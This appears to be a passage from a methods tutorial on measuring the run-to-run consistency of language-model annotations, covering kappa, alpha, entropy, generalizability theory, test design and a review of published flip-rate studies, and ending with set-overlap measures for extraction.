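Statisticians often call the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox, and they disagree about how to interpret it. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) sets out the two positions. Gwet objects to kappa's chance term because it treats every label as if the rater had assigned it at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that it is difficult for any measure to be reliable when the subjects differ little.

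For the injury reports, the low kappa reflects a real problem, because only 10 of the 30 reports marked "yes" in the first run are marked "yes" again in the second. A safety officer who pulls up the reports marked as injuries would get a largely different set from each run, which the 96 per cent agreement doesn't show. The low kappa matters less if the company only wants to know what share of incidents involved injuries, since both runs give 3 per cent.

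*Comparative assessment of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 for structured ultrasound reporting* found that three runs gave identical results on 81.4 per cent of structured reports for DeepSeek-R1 and 84.2 per cent for GPT-4, while Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for several runs, was 0.138 and −0.005 respectively. The study attributes the low kappa values to a skewed outcome, since the models classified nearly all the reports as "structured", and it treats the agreement rates as more meaningful. That is reasonable if nobody needs to identify the exceptions, but a kappa near zero also means that the runs barely agreed on which reports those were.

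One common remedy is the prevalence-adjusted kappa, which *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) reports beside Cohen's kappa when it compares a model with human experts. With two categories, the adjusted kappa equals twice the observed agreement minus 1. For the injury reports it is 0.92, which adds no information to the 96 per cent agreement. Reporting the flip rate, kappa and the full table of counts is more useful because it shows readers which category is unstable.

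Fleiss's kappa replaces $p_o$ with the average agreement over all pairs of runs, which is 1 minus the flip rate. It calculates $p_e$ from the pooled label frequencies of all runs, which suits repeated runs because they are interchangeable. Fleiss's kappa requires the same number of labels for every text and does not account for any order among the categories. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends Krippendorff's alpha when the number of labels varies between texts or the categories are ordered.

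Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between two labels of the same text, and $D_e$ is the average distance between any two labels in the whole data set. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Alpha and Fleiss's kappa then differ only by a small correction for sample size, and all three measures give 0.31 for the injury reports. This form also makes the idea of chance easier to accept, because alpha compares how much labels vary within a text with how much they vary across the data set, without requiring the reader to imagine a language model guessing at random.

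For numbers, the distance can be the squared difference; the documentation for *krippendorffsalpha*, a package for the statistics language R, gives the full formula. Severity scores of 2 and 3 then have a distance of 1, and scores of 1 and 5 have a distance of 16. For sets of labels, *Who Writes the Codebook?* uses a distance that gives partial credit when two sets overlap. The same idea applies to sets of extracted facts.

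Because of these options, a reliability figure means little unless the study names the measure. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, models scored short clinical summaries five times. The intraclass correlation was at least 0.88 for every model and prompt. This measure treats scores as numbers and is high when scores differ much more between texts than between runs. Fleiss's kappa, which counts only identical scores as agreement, ranged from 0.32 to 1.00 for the same runs. The correlations alone don't show how often some models changed their exact score.

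Chance-corrected measures also work poorly for comparing groups of texts with different label frequencies. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026) labelled arguments from several genres and found that alpha made some genres look less reliably labelled even though they had the highest raw agreement. Most labels in those genres fell into a few categories, so the expected disagreement was small.

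The overall alpha in that study, 0.712, can't show how much of the disagreement is variation between runs. It pools nine labels per text, from three runs of each of three models. Of the 36 pairs these labels make, 27 compare different models and 9 compare two runs of the same model, so the figure mostly reflects differences between models.

### Finding boundary texts with entropy

All the measures so far describe a whole collection. To find out which texts are unstable, a researcher can calculate the entropy of each text's labels, where $\hat{p}_{ik}$ is the share of runs that gave text $i$ category $k$:

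$$H_i = -\sum_k \hat{p}_{ik} \ln \hat{p}_{ik}$$

Entropy is 0 when all runs agree, 0.33 when ten runs split nine to one, and 0.69 when they split five to five. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of categories, which is easier to picture. It is 1.4 for the nine-to-one split and 2 for the even split. Sorting the texts from highest to lowest entropy puts the likely boundary texts first, so someone can read them and check whether the coding rules are unclear. The list should include the label counts, because entropy doesn't show which categories the runs were split between.

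Entropy is a crude filter when there are few runs. Three runs can produce only three entropy values, and a text that the model puts in one category with probability 0.9 will have zero entropy in 35 per cent of ten-run tests. A text on the boundary between categories can also have zero entropy at temperature zero, because it can get the same label every time. Camuffo and colleagues recommend estimating the variation from repeated samples at a temperature of about 1, even when the final labels come from a single output at temperature zero. These samples help find texts for which the model's probability is split between categories, but measuring how often the final labels would change requires repeats at the temperature of the final run.

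Low entropy doesn't guarantee a useful annotator either. *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing* sorted 30 model outputs for each question into six categories. For a typical question, 75 to 77 per cent of the outputs from the model Llama fell into one category, and the median entropy was about 0.6, or 1.8 effective categories. Alpha was only 0.10 to 0.18 across the tested conditions, which means that two outputs for the same question disagreed 82 to 90 per cent as often as two outputs picked from anywhere in the data. The study describes the result as a form of practical stability, but the low alpha suggests that the outputs clustered largely on categories that were common for every question.

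### Splitting the variation among its sources

Kappa, alpha and the flip rate each give one number for one kind of comparison. A researcher who has varied the prompt, the model and the run at the same time needs to know how much each contributes to the variance in the scores. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in the 1960s for educational and psychological tests, estimates this by splitting the variance into components. Kishore's tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (November 2026) applies the theory to language models.

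The tutorial's example has 120 written requests from learners of English, each asking a professor for more time. Three models score how appropriate each request is, from 0 to 5. They use four wordings of the same instructions and score every request five times with each wording, which makes 7,200 scores. With $t$ for the text, $q$ for the prompt, $m$ for the model and $r$ for the run, each score is a sum:

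$$X_{tqmr} = \mu + \nu_t + \nu_q + \nu_m + \nu_{tq} + \nu_{tm} + \nu_{qm} + \nu_{tqm} + \nu_{r:tqm,e}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $\nu_t$ is how much better or worse a text is than average, which is what the researcher wants to measure. The terms $\nu_q$ and $\nu_m$ are how much stricter or more lenient a prompt or model is with all texts. A term with two letters in its subscript is an interaction. For example, $\nu_{tm}$ is large when one model ranks a particular text much higher than the other models do. The last term contains run-to-run variation and anything left unexplained.

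Each term has a variance component. If the researcher averages the scores over $n_q$ prompts, $n_m$ models and $n_r$ runs, the relative error variance is

$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{tq}}{n_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{tm}}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{tqm}}{n_q n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{r:tqm,e}}{n_q n_m n_r}$$

The relative error variance, $\sigma^2(\delta)$, includes only the components that can change how the texts rank. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between texts, $\sigma^2_t / (\sigma^2_t + \sigma^2(\delta))$, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

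The number of runs, $n_r$, appears only in the last fraction. Repeating a run cannot reduce an error that comes from the choice of prompt or model, because every repeat contains the same error.

Kishore simulated these data by choosing the variances and generating scores from them, so the results illustrate the method but are not evidence of how real models behave. Within each combination of prompt and model, alpha across the five runs ranged from .91 to .94, which most researchers would consider excellent. The variance components were 1.089 for texts, 0.052 for the interaction of text and prompt, 0.154 for the interaction of text and model, 0.072 for the three-way interaction, and 0.108 for runs. With one prompt, one model and one run, the error variance is the sum of the last four, 0.386, and the coefficient is 1.089 / 1.475 = .74.

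| Prompts × models × runs | Calls per text | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | .74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | .78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | .84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | .88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | .93 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | .94 |

Five runs of one configuration raise the coefficient only to .78, and even infinitely many runs would raise it only to .80. Using two prompts with two models raises it to .88 with four calls per text. The alpha figures don't contradict the coefficient, because the two measure different things. Alpha between runs measures whether this model with this prompt would give the same scores again, while the coefficient of .74 measures how well its scores would match those from other acceptable prompts and models.

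If the absolute scores matter, the error also has to include the differences in strictness. The scores would matter in this way if the water company sent every report with a severity above 3 to an inspector. In Kishore's example, the corresponding coefficient for a single call is only .67.

The method's results depend on what the researcher counts as an acceptable alternative. If the three models are the only ones of interest, their disagreements about particular texts no longer count as error, and the coefficient for the 4 × 3 × 1 design rises from .93 to .98. The estimates can also be very imprecise: with only three models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for differences in model strictness runs from 0.02 to 4.1. The method treats scores as evenly spaced points on a scale, so it has to be adapted for unordered categories, for example by analysing each category separately as yes or no.

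A coefficient can also be high when the models share a bias. Kishore made the simulated models reward longer requests more than human raters did. Because this preference appeared with every model and prompt, the analysis counted it as part of the real differences between texts. Only a comparison with human scores exposed it.

In real data too, repeated runs agree more closely than runs with different configurations. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, results from odd-numbered and even-numbered repeats of the same prompts correlated at 0.98, while results from different wordings correlated at only 0.53 on average. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, average alpha was between 0.76 and 0.92 for runs of the same model, and between 0.66 and 0.72 for different models.

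*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies generalizability theory to 141 chatbot responses from a safety benchmark, which three judge models labelled as safe or unsafe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance of the average score, and disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7 per cent. Prompt wording and reruns each contributed less than 0.5 per cent. Random changes between runs largely cancel out in an average over the whole set, but Messing found that they were a large component of the variance for individual responses, so the low figure for reruns does not show that individual labels are reliable.

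Messing also calculated that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 per cent, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only a further 5 per cent, at 120 times the original cost.

The small share of variance due to prompts depends on which prompts are included. In a second analysis, of a multiple-choice test, four prompt wordings accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance. Messing had excluded a fifth wording because it did not tell the models to answer with a letter and their answers were often cut off. Including it and scoring the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share to 70 per cent.

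In Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, two trained raters and seven language models scored 120 essays by 30 learners of Chinese. With two raters and two writing tasks of each type, the coefficient was .81 for people and .71 for the models. The lower figure reflects disagreement between different models, because the analysis did not separate out repeated runs. For one model scoring one email, the coefficient was .65 when the score was meant to describe performance on that task alone, and .29 when it was meant to describe performance on email tasks in general.

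Averaging over models cannot remove the errors they share. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons. They then analysed the sources of the gap between the ratings and the pupils' later progress, rather than the sources of variation in the ratings themselves. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15 per cent of that gap.

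### Designing a repeat test

A repeat test should start with a random sample of the texts the project will label, because difficult texts exaggerate the flip rate and clean textbook examples understate it. Rare categories need extra texts. If 3 per cent of incident reports involve an injury, a random sample of 500 would contain only about 15 injury reports. The researcher can add injury reports found in an earlier run, but should present the results for these added reports separately or weight them back to their true share.

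The number of runs needed depends on the purpose. For estimating an average flip rate, adding texts usually helps more than adding runs. In the earlier example where a tenth of the texts are coin flips, 2,000 calls used for two runs of 1,000 texts give a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, compared with about 1.1 for ten runs of 200 texts. Two runs are far too few to identify which texts are unstable. A text with a probability of 0.9 on its main category changes category at least once in 18 per cent of two-run tests, 41 per cent of five-run tests and 65 per cent of ten-run tests.

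Published recommendations vary for the same reason. Ayyagari asks for at least five runs when a study reports a judge's flip rate. For single labels, Camuffo and colleagues suggest at least three prompts with ten samples each, and ideally three to five prompts with twenty samples per prompt from each of two models. The ideal design takes up to 200 calls per text, which is realistic for a pilot sample but rarely for a whole collection. They suggest at least five samples per prompt for tasks with several fields or extracted text, and at least three for each step of a pipeline.

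Every run has to start in a fresh session. In a continuing chat, the model's earlier answer is part of its input, and the model may copy it. For this reason, *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) opened a new context window for each of its eight runs.

Any cache that stores finished answers, including one in the researcher's own pipeline, also has to be off, because it returns the old answer without running the model. Ayyagari did not prevent caching and therefore describes the measured flip rates as a lower bound. Ayyagari suggests adding a short meaningless string to each request to get around a cache, but this slightly changes the input and could change the label of a borderline text. A setting that switches the cache off is better where one exists. Since server load can affect the output, it makes sense to spread the runs over different hours and days, while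 checking that the model version stays the same.

An unchanged rerun is also the right baseline for testing a new prompt. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compares how many verdicts change under each new set of instructions with how many change between two runs of the original instructions. It also examines whether verdicts near a tie change more often. It uses a separate third run to judge how close each verdict was, because otherwise the same random fluctuation could make a verdict look like a near tie and also count as a change.

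Finally, the results need confidence intervals. Ten runs of 100 texts produce 4,500 pairs of labels, but the 45 pairs for each text are closely related. If a tenth of the texts are coin flips, treating all pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, when the correct figure is about 1.5. The bootstrap avoids this mistake by resampling whole texts:

1. Draw as many texts as the sample contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
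2. Keep all the runs of each text together, and calculate the flip rate or alpha for the new sample.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

For the 1,000 injury reports, this gives a flip rate between about 2.8 and 5.2 per cent, and a kappa between roughly 0.15 and 0.47. The range for kappa is wide because kappa depends heavily on the 10 reports that both runs marked "yes". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends bootstrap intervals for Fleiss's kappa too, and points to an R script from Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*.

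Such an interval accounts for the choice of texts but not the choice of prompt or model. Messing tested the effect of overlooking this in comparisons of chatbot answers, taking the average over three judges and five prompts as the true value. With 2,000 comparisons, 95 per cent intervals from one judge and one prompt contained that value only 78 per cent of the time. Adding texts had narrowed the intervals without moving them closer to that average.

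## How often do category labels change between identical runs?

In one of the first broad counts of changed answers, Atil and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature zero. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6 per cent of the navigation questions, which ask whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point, but on only 50 of the 100 college mathematics questions.

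Most of GPT-4o's unstable mathematics answers switched between right and wrong. It answered 88 questions correctly in at least one run but only 44 of those correctly in every run, so the other 44 were right in some runs and wrong in others. On the remaining six unstable questions, its answer changed but was always wrong. Mixtral was far less consistent, repeating its answer on just 7 per cent of the mathematics questions. On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs.

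The hosted version of Llama 3 8B repeated its answer on 22 per cent of the mathematics questions. When Atil and colleagues ran the same model on their own GPUs, without the optimisations that speed up a busy server, its results were deterministic. This is consistent with varying batch sizes causing much of the variation at temperature zero.

However, solving a mathematics problem is a poor stand-in for labelling a text because the answer depends on a chain of calculations. Later studies repeated labelling and judging tasks, and at temperature zero most found smaller changes.

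### Labelling at temperature zero

Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, had 14 models read 1,350 financial news articles and predict whether each would raise or lower the company's share price. Each model labelled every article five times. The paper's summary reports that models gave the same label all five times on 90 to 98 per cent of articles, but the individual results vary more widely. The figure was 98.4 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, 92.3 per cent for GPT-4o, and 76.2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, a very small reasoning model.

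These figures count an unusable output, such as "neutral", as a disagreement. This lowers the result for Phi-4 Mini, because 6 per cent of its outputs were unusable. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 across the models. Since the two labels were about equally common, these values correspond to flip rates of roughly 0.6 to 7.5 per cent.

The articles were easier to label than an ordinary news feed because Megahed and colleagues kept only those that their data supplier had already marked as positive or negative. This removed the neutral articles and probably many borderline ones. The labels were stable, but no model predicted share price movements better than chance.

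Nine of the 14 models ran on the researchers' own computer, but this did not make them fully repeatable. One of the nine, Gemma 3 27B, never gave an unusable output, yet its label changed on 1.6 per cent of articles. Atil and colleagues' finding that Llama was deterministic therefore doesn't extend to every local installation.

Categories that overlap in meaning give less stable results. Alshaikh, Santana and colleagues (2026) used three models to sort 116 quotations from software developers' and project managers' forums into seven codes, including "Expressing Concerns" and "Sharing Negative Feedback". They ran each model ten times and compared every run with human labels. Without examples in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's kappa ranged from 0.363 to 0.468. By a common rule of thumb, agreement is "fair" below 0.4 and "moderate" above it, so a researcher who ran the model once could have reported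 either level. Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.363 to 0.427) and DeepSeek-Chat (0.294 to 0.354) varied less.

Kappa against human labels measures variation between runs only indirectly, because two runs can make the same number of errors on different quotations. Still, given how often Gemini used each code, the gap in kappa between its best and worst runs amounts to about ten quotations, so at least that many must have changed code.

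Ayyagari ran the largest test at temperature zero, in which models judged which of two chatbot answers was better. In the first pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers to each of 50 prompts ten times. The average flip rate was 6.4 per cent, and the verdict changed at least once on 10 prompts. The same chatbot won overall in all ten runs.

The full study used four judges. Each compared answers from ten chatbots with answers from an older version of GPT-4, on two sets of prompts called Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2:

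| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard (5,000 comparisons) | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 (8,050 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Gemini's verdict changed at least once on 12.5 per cent of the Arena-Hard comparisons. Only about a quarter of these had a single run that differed from the rest, and half were split seven to three or closer. The changes therefore came mostly from a limited set of comparisons on which the verdict varied repeatedly. No chatbot switched between beating and losing to the older GPT-4 overall, and Gemini's top three and top five chatbots were the same in every run. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's Arena-Hard top three had different members in at least half of all pairs of runs.

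The roughly fortyfold gap in flip rate between Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 may not be entirely due to the models. Ayyagari did not switch off caching, and if the service returned stored verdicts more often for Haiku, Haiku's flip rate would look too low.

### Labelling with sampling switched on

Labels usually change more often between runs when the program samples its tokens. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each on two tasks, at a temperature of 0.6. The first task was to decide whether a summary was factually consistent with its source article. Alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen 3 32B. The second was to choose the better of two chatbot conversations from the benchmark MT-Bench, or declare a tie. Alpha on this task was lower, at 0.265, 0.507 and 0.563 respectively.

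Qwen 3, the most consistent of these models, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs for 61.3 per cent of the conversations. For each of the others, at least two of the three pairs of runs differed, so its flip rate was at least 26 per cent, more than double the highest rate in Ayyagari's table.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* used far more repetitions on far fewer questions. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared two good answers to each of 29 questions 50 times at temperature 1. The published "flip rates" of 13.3 and 13.9 per cent are the share of verdicts that differed from the majority verdict for the question. The share of pairs of runs that disagree is higher, between 13 and 24 per cent if ties are rare. One question had a flip rate of 56 per cent, so its verdicts must have included first-answer wins, second-answer wins and ties, because the rate can't exceed 50 per cent with only two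 kinds of verdict.

Instability varied widely between questions. The median rate was only 4 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 6 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini, so a minority of questions raised the average. The runs were also not strictly identical, because the order of the two answers was random each time. GPT-4o-mini tended to favour whichever answer came first, so some of its changes were due to the order and count as configuration variation.

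Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, had GPT-4 and GPT-4o label ten kinds of distorted thinking, such as blaming oneself for events outside one's control, in 2,530 messages written to therapists. People agree poorly on this task. Agreement across five runs per setting, measured by Fleiss's kappa, ranged from 0.78 for GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.52 for GPT-4o at 0.7. A message could have several labels, and the main one was often more stable than these values suggest. At a temperature of 0.5, GPT-4 repeated at least one label in all five runs for over 90 per cent of messages.

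Between June and August 2026, Shvets ran the newest models in any of these tests, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max, on the Sumerian myths. They worked in their reasoning modes, through ordinary chat websites with default settings, and their label kappas between runs were as low as 0.50. The scheme was part of the difficulty, because the models received function names such as "contact", "exchange" or "disruption" without definitions.

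The table collects these results. Rows that use different measures (flip rate, alpha or the share of texts with perfect agreement) can't be ranked against each other.

| Temperature | Models released | Study | Task | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2023–24 | Atil and colleagues | Eight multiple-choice tests, with examples | 10 | Same answer in all runs: 7–99.6% |
| 0 | 2024–25 | Megahed and colleagues | Positive or negative news | 5 | Same label in all runs: 76–98% |
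| 0 | 2024–25 | *The Coin Flip Judge?* | Better of two answers | 10 | Outside the majority: 2.8% and 7.9% |
| 0 | 2025 | Alshaikh and colleagues | Seven codes, no examples | 10 | Kappa with human labels: 0.29–0.47 |
| 0 | 2025–26 | Ayyagari | Better of two answers | 10 | Flip rate: 0.13–9.7% |
| 0.5–0.7 | 2023–24 | Sharma and colleagues | Ten kinds of distorted thinking | 5 | Fleiss's kappa: 0.52–0.78 |
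| 0.6 | 2024–25 | Haldar and Hockenmaier | Consistent or inconsistent summary | 3 | Alpha: 0.33–0.79 |
| 0.6 | 2024–25 | Haldar and Hockenmaier | Better of two conversations | 3 | Alpha: 0.27–0.56 |
| 1 | 2024–25 | *The Coin Flip Judge?* | Better of two answers | 50 | Outside the majority: 13.3% and 13.9% |
| Chat default | 2026 | Shvets | Seven functions in a myth | 10 | Kappa: 0.50–0.85 |

### Why the rates differ

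The flip rate probably depends most on how close the categories are for the texts being labelled. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 2.9 per cent in Ayyagari's second pilot and 0.13 per cent in the full study. The pilot compared answers from two sibling models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. The full study used the same benchmark but compared answers from ten chatbots with answers from a 2023 GPT-4 model, and these pairs are presumably easier to tell apart. The full study also required the judge to return its verdict in a fixed format, so closeness may not explain the whole drop.

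In Shvets's results, when a run gave a passage a different function from the other runs, that function often belonged to the passage just before or after. In one myth this happened in 60 per cent of the human reader's changes, against 25 per cent expected by chance, and the tendency was often stronger in the models. Functions from opposite ends of a story are rarely confused.

How often labels change also depends on the task. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, seven open models labelled the texts from the 14 political science studies ten times at temperature 1. Labels generally changed more often in the studies that people also found difficult. For some of the models, the texts with unstable labels were also the ones on which human coders disagreed. *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that a model's reliability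 depended on which property of the lyrics it was labelling. A single average for a codebook can hide a category whose labels are close to random, and the study recommends a separate figure for each property.

Atil and colleagues also found that, across their tasks, longer outputs tended to go with less stable answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results on college mathematics illustrate this. With examples in the prompt, its ten outputs were identical, character for character, on 76 per cent of questions, and its ten answers were the same on 89 per cent. Without examples, those shares fell to 10 per cent and 46 per cent. Even with examples, its answers were often wrong. Its median accuracy was 38 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for GPT-4o, which was much less stable.

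The evidence on reasoning models is mixed. In Megahed and colleagues' test, the two DeepSeek-R1 models had the lowest perfect agreement of the 14 models. But in Haldar and Hockenmaier's test, the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 models, which reason before answering, were steadier than Llama 3.1, which doesn't. A long chain of reasoning gives small differences more chances to grow, but it may also help a model settle a case that would otherwise be a near tie. None of these studies varied the length of the reasoning while keeping the model and task fixed, so they can't separate the two effects.

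The type of scale may affect the result too. Ayyagari also had the judges score single answers to MT-Bench questions from 1 to 10, then checked how often the higher-scoring of two chatbots changed between runs. It changed 12.2 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 5.2 and 9.7 per cent when Sonnet compared two answers directly. For Gemini the rate was 5.4 per cent, about the same as for direct comparisons. The direct comparisons used different questions, so the scale is only one possible reason for Sonnet's higher rate.

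In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. The average gap between the scores of the two answers to a question was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If one answer really was slightly better, a single pair of scores would often rank it lower.

How well a model repeats its ratings can depend more on the quality being rated than on the number of points on the scale. Haldar and Hockenmaier had models rate summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 models repeated their ratings well for coherence and factual consistency but very poorly for fluency.

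Incomplete information also makes labels less stable. MT-Bench questions come in pairs, and the second often refers back to the first, as in "revise your previous answer". But Ayyagari's judges saw each question separately. Gemini's leader changed on 7.5 per cent of comparisons for second questions and 5.4 per cent for first questions, and the other three judges showed the same pattern. An annotation pipeline that cuts documents into passages can create the same problem when a passage depends on the one before it.

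Of the settings, temperature has the clearest effect. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, lowering it from 1 to 0 cut the share of minority verdicts from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. Sharma and colleagues found that raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced kappa by 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model and prompt. The choice of model had a larger effect. At both temperatures, GPT-4's kappa was at least 0.15 higher than GPT-4o's. Each model therefore needs to be tested, even at a low temperature.

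### Are newer models steadier?

Only tests that give an older and a newer model the same task can answer this, and they disagree:

- **Steadier:** On both of Haldar and Hockenmaier's tasks, reliability rose from Llama 3.1 (2024) to DeepSeek-R1 and then Qwen 3 (both 2025). Size doesn't explain this, because Llama had more than twice as many parameters as Qwen 3.
- **Less steady:** GPT-4o had a lower kappa than the older GPT-4 in every setting that Sharma and colleagues tried.
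- **No better at temperature 1, worse at zero:** GPT-4.1-mini compared with GPT-4o-mini, in *The Coin Flip Judge?*.
- **Mixed:** In Ayyagari's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower flip rate than Sonnet 4.5 when comparing answers (3.6 against 5.2 per cent), but its scores changed the leading chatbot more often (14.7 against 12.2 per cent).

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found a similar pattern in its repeated runs. The two least stable of the seven open models were Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, even though GPT-OSS-20B was among the newest tested. The Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 models were much more stable. Differences between model families seem larger than any general improvement over time.

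Larger models aren't reliably more consistent between runs. Megahed and colleagues tested a cheaper and a more expensive model from each of seven companies, and found little difference in consistency within most pairs. GPT-4o-mini repeated its label slightly more often than GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Haiku slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek was the main exception. Its larger model agreed perfectly across runs on 86 per cent of articles, and its smaller model on 76 per cent.

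Shvets's 2026 results don't show whether newer models label more consistently than older ones, because no older model did the same task. The kappas do show that recent models with reasoning switched on can still change many labels between runs when the categories are vague. The rate could be far lower for a well-defined task, as it was for Haiku, but the repeat test is still worth running on newer models.

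### How often do people contradict themselves?

Direct comparisons with human consistency are rare because most projects have each person label a text only once. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that the human ratings in their benchmarks show how much different people agree, but not whether the same person would give the same rating twice. On MT-Bench, alpha was 0.478 between different people and slightly higher, 0.563, between Qwen 3's own runs, but these figures measure different kinds of agreement.

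*LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) has the fairest test among these studies. One person and GPT-4o each labelled a set of news texts by topic twice, with the same instructions and without seeing their earlier labels. Alpha between the two rounds was about 0.80 for the person and 0.93 for GPT-4o. The person contradicted their own labels nearly three times as much as the model did, relative to chance.

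People can look more consistent when the measure tolerates small changes. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), human raters scored pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then scored some pairs again after a substantial delay with the two responses in reverse order. Every repeated score was within one point of the original. This rules out large changes, but every score could still have changed by one point, which would count as complete disagreement if the scores were unordered categories.

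Shvets's expert had the lowest self-agreement, with label kappas of 0.17 to 0.29, but was much more consistent about where segments begin (0.47 to 0.73). In two of the three myths, the expert's readings mostly went through the same functions in the same order, but started a function one step earlier or later. Kappa counts every line between the two starting points as a disagreement, so someone can keep the same overall reading of a story and still score very low. The models' runs started functions in the same place much more often.

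In both studies that gave models and people the same task, the models repeated their labels more consistently, but each study had only one human annotator. In Shvets's study, the long gaps between readings also gave the expert time to develop a new interpretation. A model has no memory of earlier sessions, so a gap of several months should matter little as long as the provider leaves the model unchanged.

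## How much do extracted entities, relations and graphs change between runs?

Without a fixed list of answers, two extraction runs can differ in several ways at once. Suppose the water company twice extracts facts from its report about pump 4, the frozen controller and the flooded bay. The two runs might differ like this:

| What differs | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts appear | The lower bay flooded | No such fact |
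| Names | "pump 4" | "P-4" |
| Types | The controller is equipment | The controller is a person |
| Merging | "operator" and "night operator" are one entity | They are two entities |
| Categories, if the prompt gives none | "Electrical faults" | "Control systems" |

One difference between runs can cause another. If run 2 labels the controller as a person, a later step may merge it with the night operator. The resulting knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by relations, then lacks the controller, which is the machine that failed.

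### Measuring the overlap between two sets

Researchers can calculate a flip rate only when every run gives each text one label. Extraction produces sets of different sizes, so they compare whole sets. The simplest measure is the yield, the number of items a run finds. Dividing the standard deviation of the yield by its mean gives the coefficient of variation, which allows comparisons between large and small graphs. Neither measure shows whether two runs found the same items, just as the total number of labels in each category doesn't show whether two runs labelled each text the same way.

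Jaccard overlap does compare the content. For two sets A and B, it is the number of items in both divided by the number of items in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) illustrates the measures with two small runs. The first finds Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and the second finds Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk. The yields are 3 and 2, with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the coefficient of variation is 0.2. Only one of the four distinct names appears in both runs, so the Jaccard overlap is 0.25, even though the two temple names refer to the same building.

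Semantic matching allows for such rewordings. An embedding model turns each name into a list of numbers, and names with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists are, up to a maximum of 1. Giordano and Razniewski count two names as a match if their similarity is at least 0.95. They then average the shares of names in each run that have a match in the other run. In the example, two of the three names in the first run and both names in the second have a match, so the average is 83 per cent.

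Jaccard overlap is easy to misread because it is lower than the share of items that two runs have in common. If two runs of equal size share a fraction $s$ of their items, their overlap is $s/(2-s)$. Runs that share half their items therefore have an overlap of 0.33, and runs that share 80 per cent have an overlap of 0.67.

### Ten crawls of ancient Babylon

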